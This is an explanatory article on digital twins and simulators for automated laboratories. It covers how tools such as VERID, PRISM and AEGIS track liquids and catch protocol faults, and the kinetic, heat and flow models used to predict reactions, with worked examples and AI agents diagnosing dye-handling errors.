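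The team then ran a qPCR protocol from the system on physical robots, and it finished without human intervention. The test wells gave strong signals, the control wells stayed at the baseline, and the fluorescence was consistent with a scientist's manual run. The team also generated a protocol for Cell Painting, which stains parts of cells with fluorescent dyes. All six models passed its simulation at the first attempt, but the laboratory lacked a plate washer and a suitable microscope, so the team did not run it on robots. One successful protocol is therefore the only physical evidence for the twin's predictions. Estimating a false-clearance rate would require physical runs of many approved protocols, including some that fail.

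*PRISM* states that success in the simulation does not guarantee scientific accuracy, "as we do not simulate liquid physics, chemical reactions, or biological processes." A researcher therefore reviews each protocol after it passes. This review is necessary because some models scaled reagent volumes to impractical levels during planning. A collision check would accept those volumes, since the robot makes much the same movements whatever is in the pipette.

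### Keeping an account of liquids and tips

VERID fills part of this gap. Google Research announced it on 16 October 2026 in a post titled *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes how VERID works and reports tests of it with food dyes and water.

The core of VERID is a continuously updated record of everything on the robot's deck. It lists the position of each item and the shape, contents, liquid volume and liquid height of each container. The height matters because a pipette tip must go below the surface without touching the bottom. In a flat-bottomed well with a cross-section of 33 square millimetres, 100 microlitres is about 3 millimetres deep, and a 10-microlitre error shifts the surface by 0.3 millimetres.

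An agent can query this record before it plans. It then submits the protocol in sections, and the software tests each section in four steps:

1. Copy the current record.
2. Carry out the commands on the copy, subtracting and adding volumes, marking tips as used and moving the clock forward.
3. Reject the section if a command is impossible, for example because it draws from an empty well, overfills a full one or pipettes into a plate with its lid on.
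4. If the section passes, check it again against the live record and send it to the robot.

The calculation is mostly arithmetic, so it can skip over incubations and finish quickly. PRISM's simulated robots, by contrast, move in real time.

Geometry still matters. In one test, an agent running on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to lower all eight tips of a pipetting head into a trough of dye. The simulator rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then mixed the dye with seven tips, which span 63.0 millimetres, and took its samples with two groups of four. Someone reading the code would probably not notice the 0.8-millimetre difference, which would have caused a crash on the physical robot.

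The record also shows whether the containers have enough room for a plan. The agent had to bring 12 millilitres of each dye to a set strength in troughs that hold 15.7 millilitres. Filling a trough from 12 millilitres to the brim dilutes the dye by a factor of only 1.3, and the stocks might have needed more dilution than that. Measuring each stock beforehand would have required its own dilution series, so the agent planned to top up each trough, measure the result, remove some of the liquid and dilute the rest.

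Because the record survives an interruption, a run can continue from the point of failure. In the same experiment, communication with the robot failed while it was working on the fourth dye. The agent resumed from there without repeating the first three. In another experiment, an instrument error occurred after the robot had finished pipetting. The agent took the plate out of the reader, recalibrated the empty reader and completed the measurement.

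### How errors build up in the account

The software's record of volumes drifts from the actual volumes if the robot does not deliver the amount the software subtracts. For transfers of 200 microlitres or more, the RAINBOT robot of Ayeche and colleagues delivered an average volume within 2% of the target, and individual dispenses had a standard deviation of 1.1% to 4.5%.

Suppose a robot takes 48 portions of 200 microlitres from a reservoir, and each is on average 4 microlitres (2%) too large, with a standard deviation of 9 microlitres (4.5%). The systematic error adds up to 48 × 4 = 192 microlitres. Independent random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total is only 9 × √48, or about 62 microlitres. Calibrating the average is therefore more useful than reducing the scatter, at least for predicting when a reservoir will run out. Evaporation adds to the error, even when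 the robot is idle.

A simple improvement is to store an estimated volume and its uncertainty for each container. The twin can then stop a run when the reservoir might be empty, instead of waiting until the estimate reaches zero. Weighing the reservoir, or detecting the liquid's surface with the pipette, would reset both values. VERID updates its record with information from the hardware during a run, but its simulation is deterministic, so every simulated run of a protocol from the same starting record gives the same volumes.

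### A dilution that passed the simulation and failed

Even when the volumes are exactly right, the modelled concentrations can be wrong. Delley and colleagues found this when an agent set out to measure how the absorbance of four food dyes changes with concentration. The agent planned a serial dilution, in which the robot moves half the contents of each well into the next, which already holds an equal volume of water, so the concentration should halve at each step. The robot made two 11-step series of each dye, one from a trough and one from a tube.

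VERID accepted the protocol, but the plate reader showed that the concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step for the red, green and yellow dyes, and 1.6 to 1.8 for blue. Series that should have matched also differed greatly.

These errors compound. Let f be the fraction of a well's dye that moves to the next well. If all the wells have equal volumes, the concentration falls by a factor of 1/f at each step. The account assumes that half the liquid contains half the dye, so f = 0.5 and the factor is 2. If the factor is 1.45 instead, eleven steps give

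1.45¹¹ ≈ 60, compared with 2¹¹ = 2,048.

The last well would contain about 34 times as much dye as the account predicts, so an experimenter who trusted the account would mistake a moderately dilute solution for a very weak one.

The agent noticed the discrepancy and suggested that the robot had not mixed the wells enough. A human operator then watched side-view video of the plate and found two causes. The robot dispensed, mixed and drew up liquid at its default height, with the tips at the very bottom of the wells, so the dye, which is denser than water, stayed in a layer there. About 68% to 70% of the dye moved on at each step. Some tips were also partly blocked because they pressed flat against the well floor. In some wells no dye came out until the tip lifted, which explains the differences between series.

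The agent changed the protocol to keep the tips 1.5 millimetres above the bottom. It also changed the mixing, so that the robot drew up 100 microlitres near the bottom and released it near the surface, four times per column. The dilution factors rose to between 1.92 and 1.99, and results from the trough and the tube agreed to within 0.02.

This is a large improvement, but small errors compound over a long series. If the same factor held for all eleven steps, the final dilution would be about 1,310-fold at 1.92 and 1,940-fold at 1.99. After only three steps, the solution would be 13% too concentrated at 1.92, which would fail a 5% limit, and 1.5% too concentrated at 1.99.

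Nothing in the original protocol would have made the simulator reject it, since every well held enough liquid, every tip was clean and nothing collided. If an assessor had used this twin to test whether agents can make accurate dilutions, an agent that left the tips at the bottom would have scored as well as one that raised them. A simple correction for this robot could be to use f = 0.69 for the original height and mixing, and about 0.51 for the repaired version. But the blue dye needs a different value of f, and other liquids, wells and mixing speeds would need their own measurements.

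### Dye that stayed on the tips

The workaround for the collision caused a similar problem in the eight-tip experiment. After the simulator rejected the eight-tip move, the agent mixed each trough with tips 1 to 7 and left tip 8 dry. When it later used all eight tips to prepare samples, the wells filled by tip 8 had 28% to 47% lower absorbance than the others. It looked as if tip 8 was delivering too little.

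The agent stopped and designed a test. With eight dry tips, the readings were almost identical, so tip 8 worked normally. When tips 1 to 7 had mixed the trough first, tip 8 again gave a reading about 28% lower. When the agent instead mixed with tips 2 to 8 and left tip 1 dry, tip 1 gave the low reading and tip 8 was normal. The seven wet tips were delivering too much dye, because concentrated dye clung to their inner walls and washed off in the next well.

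The agent estimated the extra dye at 4.9 microlitres, on top of the intended 12. This also explained why the wells meant to hold 24 and 12 microlitres of dye did not differ by a factor of two. With the extra dye, they contained 28.9 and 16.9 microlitres, a ratio of 1.71. This is 14.5% below 2, in line with the measurements.

A detailed record of what each tip had done helped to find the cause. Repeating the experiment would not have revealed it, because the same tips would have been wet each time. Delley and colleagues argue that VERID helps in such cases mainly by linking the deck state, commands, video and measurements on one timeline. This makes VERID more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

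### Agents that learn what the account leaves out

In the third study, agents had to use the physical robot to work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures. Each agent received four mixtures of two dyes, samples of the pure dyes, one 96-well plate, a limited number of tips and images from an overhead colour camera. The correct answers came from a plate reader whose readings the agents never saw. The score is the error in the estimated composition, so zero is perfect.

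In the first challenge, an agent that could look at its results and plan further experiments scored 85 (lower is better), compared with 205 for an agent that had to plan everything in advance. In the next challenge, an agent's estimates got worse over several rounds, and its score rose from 247 to 307. It had added small amounts of concentrated dye to the unknown mixtures, but the small volumes varied and the colours exceeded the camera's range. The agent worked out both problems from the pattern of its errors and wrote down limits for future use. A later agent with access to these notes scored 58 on a new challenge. Notes did not help agents that had to plan everything in advance, whose scores went from 142 to 162.

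These are single runs, and some pairs of dyes are much harder to tell apart than others, so the fivefold improvement may partly reflect easier mixtures. The agents also found that nearly empty wells produced air bubbles, that dye settled into layers in unmixed wells, and that the walls of the outer wells appeared in the camera's view. VERID models volumes and tips but none of these effects. To run the same challenge in simulation, an assessor would have to add them, along with a realistic model of the camera.

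VERID stores such findings as written rules and formulas in a knowledge base that later agents can read. This helps those agents in the laboratory, but does not by itself change how the simulator calculates a transfer. An agent tested in the twin without the knowledge base will get no warning about tip height, and the simulator will not penalise a bad choice. To make the test more realistic, someone has to add the findings to the simulator too.

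### Ordinary simulators and assay rules

Many laboratories already test protocols without a full twin. Opentrons provides a simulator that runs a protocol's code without a robot and catches syntax errors and misused commands. PyLabRobot, an open-source library for controlling liquid handlers from several manufacturers, tracks volumes and tips while a script runs. VERID builds on PyLabRobot, and according to Delley and colleagues, its main addition is that it keeps this record from one script to the next and across instruments.

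These tools check whether a robot can carry out its instructions, but not whether the instructions make sense for the experiment. For example, qPCR normally includes a control with no DNA template, which should give no signal. If the robot uses the same tip for a template and then for the control, it contaminates the control. The tools would still pass this protocol because the code is valid, the volumes are right and nothing collides, even though the results would be useless.

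*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 22 written rules for common laboratory procedures. They include using fresh tips for controls, mixing after every dilution step, and dispensing protein standards from weakest to strongest to limit carryover. A language model reads the protocol's code together with the rules and reports any violations. A full account of the deck, like VERID's, contains much of the same information, such as which tip has touched which liquid, but the software also needs a rule to identify when reusing a tip is a mistake.

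The team tested the checker on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained a deliberate error. The other 11, from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library, were supposed to be correct, but two of them reused tips wrongly. After correcting the labels, the team measured an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. Combining the rules with a language model worked better than using either alone. However, each deliberate error broke one of the written rules, so the test shows how reliably the checker applies those rules but not how it would handle errors they don't cover.

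The tools therefore let different faults through:

| Tool | What it checks or tracks | A fault it can catch before the run | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opentrons simulator | Code and commands | A syntax error | A tip shared between a sample and a control |
| PyLabRobot | Volumes and tips in one script | Drawing from an empty well | A well that an earlier script emptied |
| PRISM | Robot movements and plate positions | A plate pushed into a closed device | A seal left on a plate |
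| MATTERIX | Motion, contact, particles and device states | A beaker set down beyond the edge of a table | A clogged pipette tip |
| VERID | Deck layout, volumes, tips and time across runs | Eight tips that do not fit a trough | Dye that stays at the bottom of a well |
| AEGIS rule checker | Code and 22 assay rules | A tip shared between a sample and a control | A dispense that delivers too little |

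Some faults appear only when the robot is running. Expensive liquid handlers from companies such as Hamilton and Tecan monitor the pressure in the pipette and can detect many failed transfers, but the OT-2 has no such sensor. The second part of AEGIS adds a camera, takes four images of the tip for each transfer, and compares them with images of normal transfers. If the result is unclear, a vision-language model decides whether to pause the robot.

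In live tests, the monitor detected a missing tip in all five attempts. It detected partial dispenses in three of five attempts with red dye and three of five with yellow. When Setty and colleagues sent every transfer to the vision-language model, it detected all ten partial dispenses of dye, but the projected cost rose from $1.63 to $10.33 per plate. With water, the normal monitor detected none of five partial dispenses, and the more expensive version detected one, with low confidence, because a clear liquid in a clear tip is barely visible to the camera. A laboratory that tests its monitoring with food dye could therefore get much better results than it would with the colourless solutions it uses every day.

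## Modelling reactions, heat and flow

If liquids only mix, the twin just has to record volumes and tips. Once they react, the contents of a well keep changing after the robot has left it, and the twin has to calculate how fast. Darvish and colleagues use simple kinetics that apply only within temperature limits the user chooses. Predicting yields requires rate laws for the chemistry, a heat balance for the temperature and, if the reaction takes place in a tube, a model of the flow. Chemical engineers have used these equations for decades, but the parameters are hard to determine because several sets of values often fit the same data.

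### Rate laws

A rate law gives the speed of a reaction in terms of the concentrations present. Suppose a food dye fades in warm solution, and the amount that fades each minute is proportional to the amount left. If C is the dye's concentration and t is time, the rate law is

dC/dt = −kC.

The left-hand side is the change in concentration per minute. The rate constant k determines how fast the dye reacts, and the minus sign means that its concentration falls. Chemists call this a first-order reaction because C appears to the first power. The solution is C = C₀e^(−kt), where C₀ is the starting concentration. The conversion, or fraction that has reacted, is 1 − e^(−kt).

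Most reactions involve several substances, and the model needs an equation for each. Nasruddin, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hybridised mechanistic and machine learning digital twins*, model a reaction in which A and B form a product P, which then reacts with more A to form a by-product W. If each letter stands for a concentration, the equations are

dA/dt = −k₁AB − k₂AP
dB/dt = −k₁AB
dP/dt = k₁AB − k₂AP
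dW/dt = k₂AP.

The rate k₁AB depends on both concentrations because A and B have to meet before they can react. Each mole of B consumed forms one mole of P, and each mole of P consumed forms one mole of W, so B + P + W must stay constant. A programmer can verify the software by checking that this total doesn't change.

### Temperature and heat

Most reactions speed up as they get warmer. The usual description is the Arrhenius law,

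k = k₀e^(−Eₐ/RT),

where T is the temperature in kelvin and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. The activation energy Eₐ determines how strongly the rate depends on temperature, and k₀ is a scale factor. If someone has already measured the rate constant at a reference temperature, it is easier to write

k(T) = k_ref × exp[(Eₐ/R)(1/T_ref − 1/T)].

Suppose the dye's rate constant is 0.020 per minute at 333 K (60 °C), and the laboratory has made no measurements at other temperatures. An activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol) fits the data perfectly, but so does 70, because at the reference temperature the exponent is zero whatever the value of Eₐ. At 353 K (80 °C), the two values give different predictions for a 15-minute run:

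| Activation energy | Rate constant at 353 K | Conversion after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kJ/mol | 0.020 × 5.14 = 0.103 per minute | 1 − e^(−1.54) ≈ 79% |
| 70 kJ/mol | 0.020 × 4.19 = 0.084 per minute | 1 − e^(−1.26) ≈ 72% |

Repeating the experiment at 333 K a hundred times would give a very precise rate constant at that temperature but would not show which row is right.

The temperature in these formulas is that of the liquid, which may differ from the setting on the heater. For a small, well-stirred vessel on a heating block, the heat balance is

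mc(dT/dt) = hS(T_block − T) + (−ΔH)rV.

The left-hand side is the heat that goes into warming the liquid, which has mass m and specific heat c. The first term on the right is the heat that flows in from the block. By Newton's law of cooling, it is proportional to the temperature difference, the contact area S and a heat-transfer coefficient h. The last term is the heat from the reaction, where r is the reaction rate per unit volume, V is the volume, and ΔH is the heat of reaction, which is negative if the reaction gives off heat.

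The reaction of a dilute dye releases too little heat to matter. But if a reaction that gives off 50 kJ/mol went to completion in water at one mole per litre, the water would warm by about 12 K if no heat escaped. As the water warmed, the reaction would speed up and release heat faster, so the model needs to solve the rate law and the heat balance together.

Ignoring warm-up time can cause a large error. Suppose the dye solution starts at 298 K on a block at 353 K, and the temperature gap between them shrinks by 63% every two minutes. If the activation energy is 80 kJ/mol, conversion after 15 minutes is about 67%, compared with 79% for a solution that starts at 353 K. A modeller who assumed 353 K throughout would calculate an activation energy of about 64 kJ/mol. A thermometer error has a similar effect. If the liquid is 2.6 K cooler than the thermometer reads, a reaction with an activation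 energy of 80 kJ/mol reaches 72% conversion, which is the value expected for 70 kJ/mol at the indicated temperature.

### Flow through a tube

Many automated laboratories pump reactants through a narrow heated tube instead of mixing them in a flask. A narrow tube has a large wall area relative to its volume, so the liquid heats quickly and evenly. The average time the liquid spends in the tube is the residence time, τ = V/q, where V is the tube's volume and q is the flow rate. The tube reactor in *Self-Building Labs* holds about 3.9 millilitres, so at 0.78 millilitres a minute the residence time is five minutes.

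The simplest flow model is plug flow, in which each slice of liquid moves down the tube without mixing with its neighbours. Each slice behaves like a tiny flask, so the same rate laws apply, with the residence time τ in place of time t.

This lets researchers collect many data points in one run. Wagner, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Dynamic Flow Experimentation for Rapid Kinetic Fitting of Transition Metal Catalysis*, start with a fast flow and gradually slow the pumps, so each slice of fluid spends a little longer in the reactor than the last. An instrument analyses the outflow every three minutes, and a run yields up to about 20 data points. Waiting for the reactor to settle at each residence time would use far more material. The software calculates each slice's residence time by assuming ideal plug flow, so any mixing along the tube makes those times wrong.

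Some mixing always occurs, because liquid in the middle of a tube moves faster than liquid near the wall. Knoll, Silber and colleagues (2025), in *FlowMat*, a free toolbox for modelling flow reactors, include two standard ways to describe it. The tanks-in-series model replaces the tube with a row of N equal, perfectly mixed tanks. For tank number j,

dCⱼ/dt = (q/ΔV)(Cⱼ₋₁ − Cⱼ) + rⱼ.

The first term is the inflow from the previous tank minus the outflow to the next, ΔV is the volume of one tank, and rⱼ is the rate at which the reaction adds or removes the substance. A single tank represents a stirred vessel, and an infinite number gives plug flow. The axial-dispersion model instead treats the tube as continuous:

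∂C/∂t = D(∂²C/∂z²) − u(∂C/∂z) + r.

Here z is the distance along the tube and u is the speed of the liquid. The term with u describes how the flow carries the substance downstream, and the term with the dispersion coefficient D describes how the substance spreads out.

Mixing lowers the conversion because some of the dye leaves early. With an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol, a temperature of 353 K and a residence time of 15 minutes, conversion is 79% in plug flow, 76% in ten tanks in series, 71% in three and 61% in one.

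The laboratory can measure mixing without a reaction by injecting a short pulse of a stable dye and recording its colour at the outlet. The mean arrival time gives the true residence time. In a model of N equal stirred tanks in series, the variance of the arrival times divided by the square of their mean is 1/N, so a standard deviation of 10% of the mean corresponds to 100 tanks.

More elaborate flow models are simplified too. Nasruddin and colleagues also simulated the liquid as moving particles, which shows how reactants spread through the tube. They represented the coiled reactor as a straight tube, which makes the simulation simpler but leaves out the swirling in bends that helps mix the liquid.

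### Different parameters, same data

To calibrate a model like these, software usually minimises a weighted sum of squares,

Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ(θ))² / σᵢ²,

where yᵢ is a measurement, fᵢ(θ) is the prediction with parameters θ, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives precise measurements more weight. As Laky and colleagues explain, if the errors are normally distributed with known variances, minimising this sum gives the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

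As with the dye's strength and the pipette's error, a good fit doesn't guarantee correct parameters. Suppose a tube set to 353 K gives 72% conversion after 15 minutes, and a separate flask experiment has established the rate constant at 333 K. The result is consistent with an activation energy of 70 kJ/mol and plug flow, but also with 80 kJ/mol if the tube mixes like three tanks, or 80 kJ/mol with plug flow if the liquid is 2.6 K below the set temperature. The conversions predicted by these explanations agree to within about half a percentage point, so this run can't distinguish them.

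These explanations can still predict different results for another run. If the residence time doubles to 30 minutes, the first explanation and the cool-liquid explanation both predict 92% conversion, while the three-tank explanation predicts 88%. Telling the first and cool-liquid explanations apart would require a second thermometer.

A parameter is called identifiable if the available data can determine its value. The activation energy is not identifiable from data at 333 K alone, however precise the measurements. In a one-hour run at 353 K, the two values give different conversions, 99.8% and 99.3%, but ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference. A fitting program may report a single "best" value in either case, so the modeller also needs to check its uncertainty.

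### Choosing the next experiment

Model-based design of experiments uses the current model to calculate how informative each possible run would be. The calculation uses the information matrix M described earlier, which combines the model's sensitivities with the measurement errors. Laky and colleagues add the information from earlier experiments to that of the proposed one. The inverse of the total approximates the variances and covariances of the parameter estimates after the new run.

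In the dye example, the sensitivity of the conversion to the activation energy is

kt·e^(−kt) × (1/R)(1/T_ref − 1/T).

The first factor depends on when the robot takes the sample. It is small at the start, when little dye has reacted, and at the end, when nearly all of it has. It peaks at kt = 1, when 63% has reacted, which takes 10 to 12 minutes at 353 K. The second factor is zero at 333 K and grows as the temperature rises above or falls below that value.

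At 11 minutes, the predictions for 70 and 80 kJ/mol differ by about 7.5 percentage points. If the rate constant at 333 K is known exactly and each reading has a standard deviation of 2 points, one sample would give the activation energy with a standard deviation of about 2.7 kJ/mol. Four independent samples would halve that uncertainty. A cooler run at 313 K could separate the two predictions by 8.5 points, but it would take nearly five hours.

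With several unknown parameters, a run may greatly improve one estimate and do nothing for another. The software therefore needs a rule for comparing whole matrices. Most rules use the eigenvalues of M, each of which measures how much information the data contain about one combination of parameters. Laky and colleagues' software offers four:

| Criterion | What the software optimises | Practical effect |
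|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | The determinant of M, as large as possible | Reduces overall uncertainty but may neglect a poorly known parameter |
| A-optimality | The sum of the parameters' variances, as small as possible | Gives priority to large uncertainties |
| E-optimality | The smallest eigenvalue of M, as large as possible | Improves the least certain combination of parameters |
| ME-optimality | The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, as small as possible | Makes the information more even across parameters |

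D-optimality is the easiest criterion to build into this kind of software, but a modeller worried about one poorly known activation energy might do better with E-optimality.

All four criteria use sensitivities calculated at the current parameter estimates. If those estimates are far off, the recommended run may be a poor choice, so researchers usually alternate between running an experiment and refitting the model. Another approach is to vary the parameters over their whole plausible range. *Integrated In Vitro/In Silico Uncertainty Quantification Method for Protein Crystallization Models* does this for lysozyme, a protein found in egg white. Before starting the experiments, the team calculated which measurement times would be most informative. After fitting the model, they ran it many times with parameters drawn from the estimated range, which gave a spread of predictions instead of a single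 curve.

These methods also assume that the equations are right. A program designed only to estimate the dye's activation energy will keep sampling near 63% conversion. Nothing in its objective favours a long run, even though one might reveal that the coloured solution is undergoing a second reaction.

### Errors that fitting cannot fix

If the equations have the wrong form, some error remains even with the best possible parameters. Modellers call this model discrepancy.

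Suppose a product forms with a rate constant of 0.10 per minute and then breaks down with a rate constant of 0.02 per minute, but the modeller doesn't know about the breakdown. For the first five minutes, a one-step model with k = 0.093 per minute matches the true yield to within a percentage point. The true yield then peaks at 67% after about 20 minutes and falls to 37% after an hour, when the model predicts 99.6%. Including later data in the fit would change k, but a one-step model's yield can only rise. An agent working in this twin would learn to leave the reaction running as long as possible.

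A common precaution is to fit several mechanisms and compare them. Wagner and colleagues automated this for three metal-catalysed reactions, including a palladium-catalysed step towards the drug olanzapine. They took the known mechanism for the palladium reaction and added each possible combination of three side reactions, which gave eight candidate models. The software fitted all eight and selected the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The experiments and fitting took about eight hours in total.

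Adding a side reaction to a model usually reduces the fitting error, whether or not the reaction really occurs, because the model has more parameters to adjust. Wagner and colleagues also tried criteria that penalise extra parameters and got comparable results. The selected model fitted most of the measured substances well but fitted one of the starting materials poorly. The team attributes the poor fit to a decomposition pathway more complex than the one in the model. The software chooses the best model from a list and cannot add mechanisms that are missing from it.

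A mechanism can also change with the starting material. The team repeated the palladium experiments with two close relatives of the original compound. Adding a methoxy group slowed the reaction but did not change which step was slowest. A trifluoromethyl group sped up that step so much that a different one became the slowest. A simplified rate law based on the original slowest step would therefore fail for this compound, even though the molecules have similar structures.

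Poor mixing violates the assumption in rate laws that the concentration is the same throughout the vessel. If two solutions react faster than they mix, the measured rate depends mainly on the stirring. Software can still fit a rate constant to the data, but it applies only to that container and stirring speed, and will be wrong if the robot mixes more vigorously. An unusually low activation energy can be a warning sign, because heating speeds up mixing much less than it speeds up most reactions.

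Modelling reactions with machine learning still requires the right equations. Nasruddin and colleagues trained a physics-informed neural network, which learns to fit the data while also satisfying the rate laws. It estimated rate constants to within 2%, even when trained on only a third of the data points for one of the reactions. The rate laws make up for the missing data, but only if they are correct. If they left out a side reaction, they would bias the network's predictions.

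Another option is a surrogate model, a statistical model used in place of a slower simulation. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) recommends using surrogates only for conditions within the range of their training data.

### Predictions beyond the calibrated range

A mechanistic model is more likely to work outside the range it was fitted to, because the Arrhenius law and the rate laws still apply there if the mechanism stays the same. *Modeling the Reaction Process for the Synthesis of Ethyl Chrysanthemate* tested this with a kinetic model of a reaction that produces an ester. The team fitted the model to flow experiments that lasted less than a minute at 110 to 140 °C, then used it to predict the yields of three-hour experiments in a stirred vessel at 60 and 70 °C.

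| Temperature | Predicted yield | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 54.3% | 51.6% |
| 70 °C | 49.7% | 49.4% |

The predictions were close, although the new runs were at least 40 °C cooler, lasted more than 180 times as long and used a different type of reactor. The model correctly predicted a lower yield at 70 °C but overestimated the drop, predicting 4.6 percentage points when the measured drop was 2.2. With only two test points, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from a flaw in the model or from experimental scatter. The runs may also be a weak test of how well the model predicts reaction speed. If nearly all the starting material had reacted within three hours, the final yield would depend mainly on how the main reaction competes with side reactions.

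Crystallisation is harder to model, because the size of the crystals matters as well as the amount. Engineers use a population balance, which tracks the number of crystals n of each size L:

∂n/∂t + ∂(Gn)/∂L = B₀δ(L − L₀) + (n_in − n)/τ.

The term with G describes crystals growing from one size to the next. B₀ is the rate at which new crystals appear at the smallest size, L₀, and the last term is the inflow of crystals minus the outflow. Crystals may also break or stick together. *Continuous crystallization of pharmaceutical compounds in mixed suspension mixed product removal systems* adds terms for this only if microscope images, the errors in predicted size and statistical criteria show that the model needs them. It also compares two estimates of the yield, one from what remains dissolved and one from the weight of the dry crystals. If the estimates differ, crystals may have stuck to the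 vessel or been lost during sampling, and a modeller might otherwise mistake that loss for slow growth.

The formulas for G and B₀ are often rough approximations. The review *Bridging data and theory* describes one group that replaced them with a neural network for benzophenone, a common organic solid, and kept the population balance. With 20 to 26 training experiments, the error in the predicted crystal sizes fell from 5.29% to 1.1%. Nobody has established how well this hybrid model works outside its training range. Another group in the review used a surrogate to find good settings for a three-stage crystalliser with about 140 runs of the full simulation, where an older method needed about 6,000. They did not test those settings in a physical crystalliser, so the benefit to the laboratory is unproven.

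A kinetic model's range also matters when people use it as a test bed. *Breaking the Boundaries of Bayesian Optimization Utilizing Continuous Chemistry Digital Twins* tests optimisation software on published models of flow reactions, including one step in making an antibiotic. The software starts with a poor range of conditions and must find better ones. If it moves beyond the conditions the original chemists measured, its score will depend on the model's extrapolation, which may be wrong.

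### Self-Building Labs: predicting when liquid arrives

*Self-Building Labs*, published in November 2026 by a team from the universities of Toronto and Amsterdam, shows how much of this modelling an AI agent can already do. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, built a twin of RoboChem-Flex, an existing platform that pumps reaction mixtures through a tube under a lamp. The team gave the agent photographs, videos, design files, the platform's published description and basic commands for each device, but withheld the existing control software and the map of the deck layout.

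In about 90 minutes, the agent built a 3D twin and a model of the platform's 28 fluid channels. The model tracks the route of each liquid, the contents of the syringes and the order of liquid and gas segments in the tubing. The published description already listed the channels, so the agent had to turn documentation into a working model rather than work out the plumbing itself. People also supplied some facts that the cameras could not, such as how far a needle should descend into a vial.

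The agent then calibrated the model to predict when a packet of liquid would reach each point. Each packet was normally 650 microlitres, with a little gas at both ends to separate it from the liquid around it. Optical sensors detected the change between liquid and gas at the exit of the liquid handler and at both ends of the reactor. The model assumes that a boundary moves from one sensor to the next when the pump has displaced a fixed volume D:

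∫ q(t) dt = D,

where the integral runs from the time the boundary passes the first sensor to the time it reaches the second. From five calibration runs, the agent estimated D as 1,544 microlitres from the handler to the reactor and 3,923 microlitres through the reactor. At 0.78 millilitres a minute, a boundary should therefore take 301.7 seconds to pass through the reactor.

The team tested the model on twelve transits held out from calibration. The transits lasted between 5 and 10 minutes, and every prediction was within 1.4 seconds, an error of less than 0.5%. The devices respond with a delay of similar size, so there was little room to do better. The tests included a pump stop, a half-size packet and a slower injection. However, the twelve transits came from only four runs, and boundaries in the same packet tend to have similar errors, so they provide less evidence than twelve separate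 runs would.

The model also remained accurate when the pump programme changed. In one test, the pump stopped for 45 seconds while the packet was near the outlet. The outlet sensor detected liquid for 94.48 seconds, close to the predicted 94.60. Close agreement was to be expected, because the packet takes about 49 seconds to pass without a stop, and adding the stop gives about 94. The prediction also started from the packet's measured position at the handler, so it did not include any error in how the robot had prepared the packet. The test does confirm that the liquid stopped and restarted promptly with the pump, which compressible gas in the line could have prevented.

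The agent had also built a more detailed hydraulic model that included gas compression and tubing resistance. On two test packets, both models had an average error of about 1.8 microlitres, or about 0.14 seconds of flow. The team kept the simpler model because it had fewer parameters to fit and did not need a starting gas pressure. The hydraulic model could still be useful for a different tube or a larger gas segment, where compression might matter more.

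All of these transport tests used acetonitrile, a common solvent, with the lamp off, so they validated the timing of the flow but not the photochemistry. The agent later ran ten experiments with a light-driven reaction, varying the amounts of one reactant and the catalyst and the time under the lamp. It measured the outcome as a ratio of two signals, one from the product and one from a part of the molecules that serves as a reference. The seven runs in the main comparison gave ratios of 0.30 to 0.36, but the twin had not predicted these values.

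Those results would also be a weak basis for a kinetic model. In three runs that differed only in residence time, the ratio was 0.356 after 5 minutes, 0.344 after 10 and 0.360 after 15. The reaction may have nearly stopped within 5 minutes, or random variation may have hidden a trend. The team repeated only one run and excluded the repeat because the packet had broken up. The repeat gave a ratio of 0.305, compared with 0.360 for the intact packet. If the breakup caused the difference, a flow problem can be mistaken for a chemical effect.

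A twin of the photochemistry would also need a model of the light, since the reaction rate depends on how much light reaches the liquid. *Closed-loop photoreactor design enabled by machine learning and digital twins* describes a model that traces rays from the lamp to calculate how much light enters each of a reactor's 16 vials. The team checked the results by chemical actinometry, which measures light through a reaction with a known response to it, and reports excellent agreement. A similar check on RoboChem-Flex would show whether the model correctly calculates the light reaching the tube before it is used to fit the reaction's rate constants.

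### Digital Twin for Chemical Science: predicting a spectrum

Some twins model the measuring instrument along with the chemistry. Digital Twin for Chemical Science, which Berkeley Lab announced in February 2026, does this for ambient-pressure X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy. In this technique, X-rays knock electrons out of atoms at a surface, and the electrons' energies indicate which elements are present and how they are bonded. The surface can be in contact with gas or liquid during the measurement, so researchers can watch a reaction as it happens. But signals from different substances can overlap, and interpreting them can take weeks or months.

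The software's "forward loop" starts from a network of possible reactions and their rate constants. It calculates how the amount of each substance changes over time, converts the amounts into a predicted spectrum and compares this with the measured one. The "inverse loop" starts from the measured spectrum and searches for reactions and rate constants that could have produced it. According to the preprint *Digital Twin for Chemical Sciences (DTCS)* (2024), the experimental data constantly update the outputs.

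The developers tested the system on silver in contact with water. Water can break up on silver, leaving oxygen atoms and hydroxyl groups on the surface. More water molecules can attach to these or form layers on top. The twin predicted within minutes how, when and where the oxygen-containing substances would appear. Berkeley Lab reports that the predictions matched established experiments and theory, but its announcement gives no figure for the error.

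Silver and water are also a fairly easy test, because researchers had already studied this surface in detail. *Initial Steps in Forming the Electrode–Electrolyte Interface* had combined quantum-mechanical calculations of the surface with the same kind of spectroscopy. Matching known results is a sensible first check on new software, but it is weaker evidence that the inverse loop could find the right mechanism for an unfamiliar surface.

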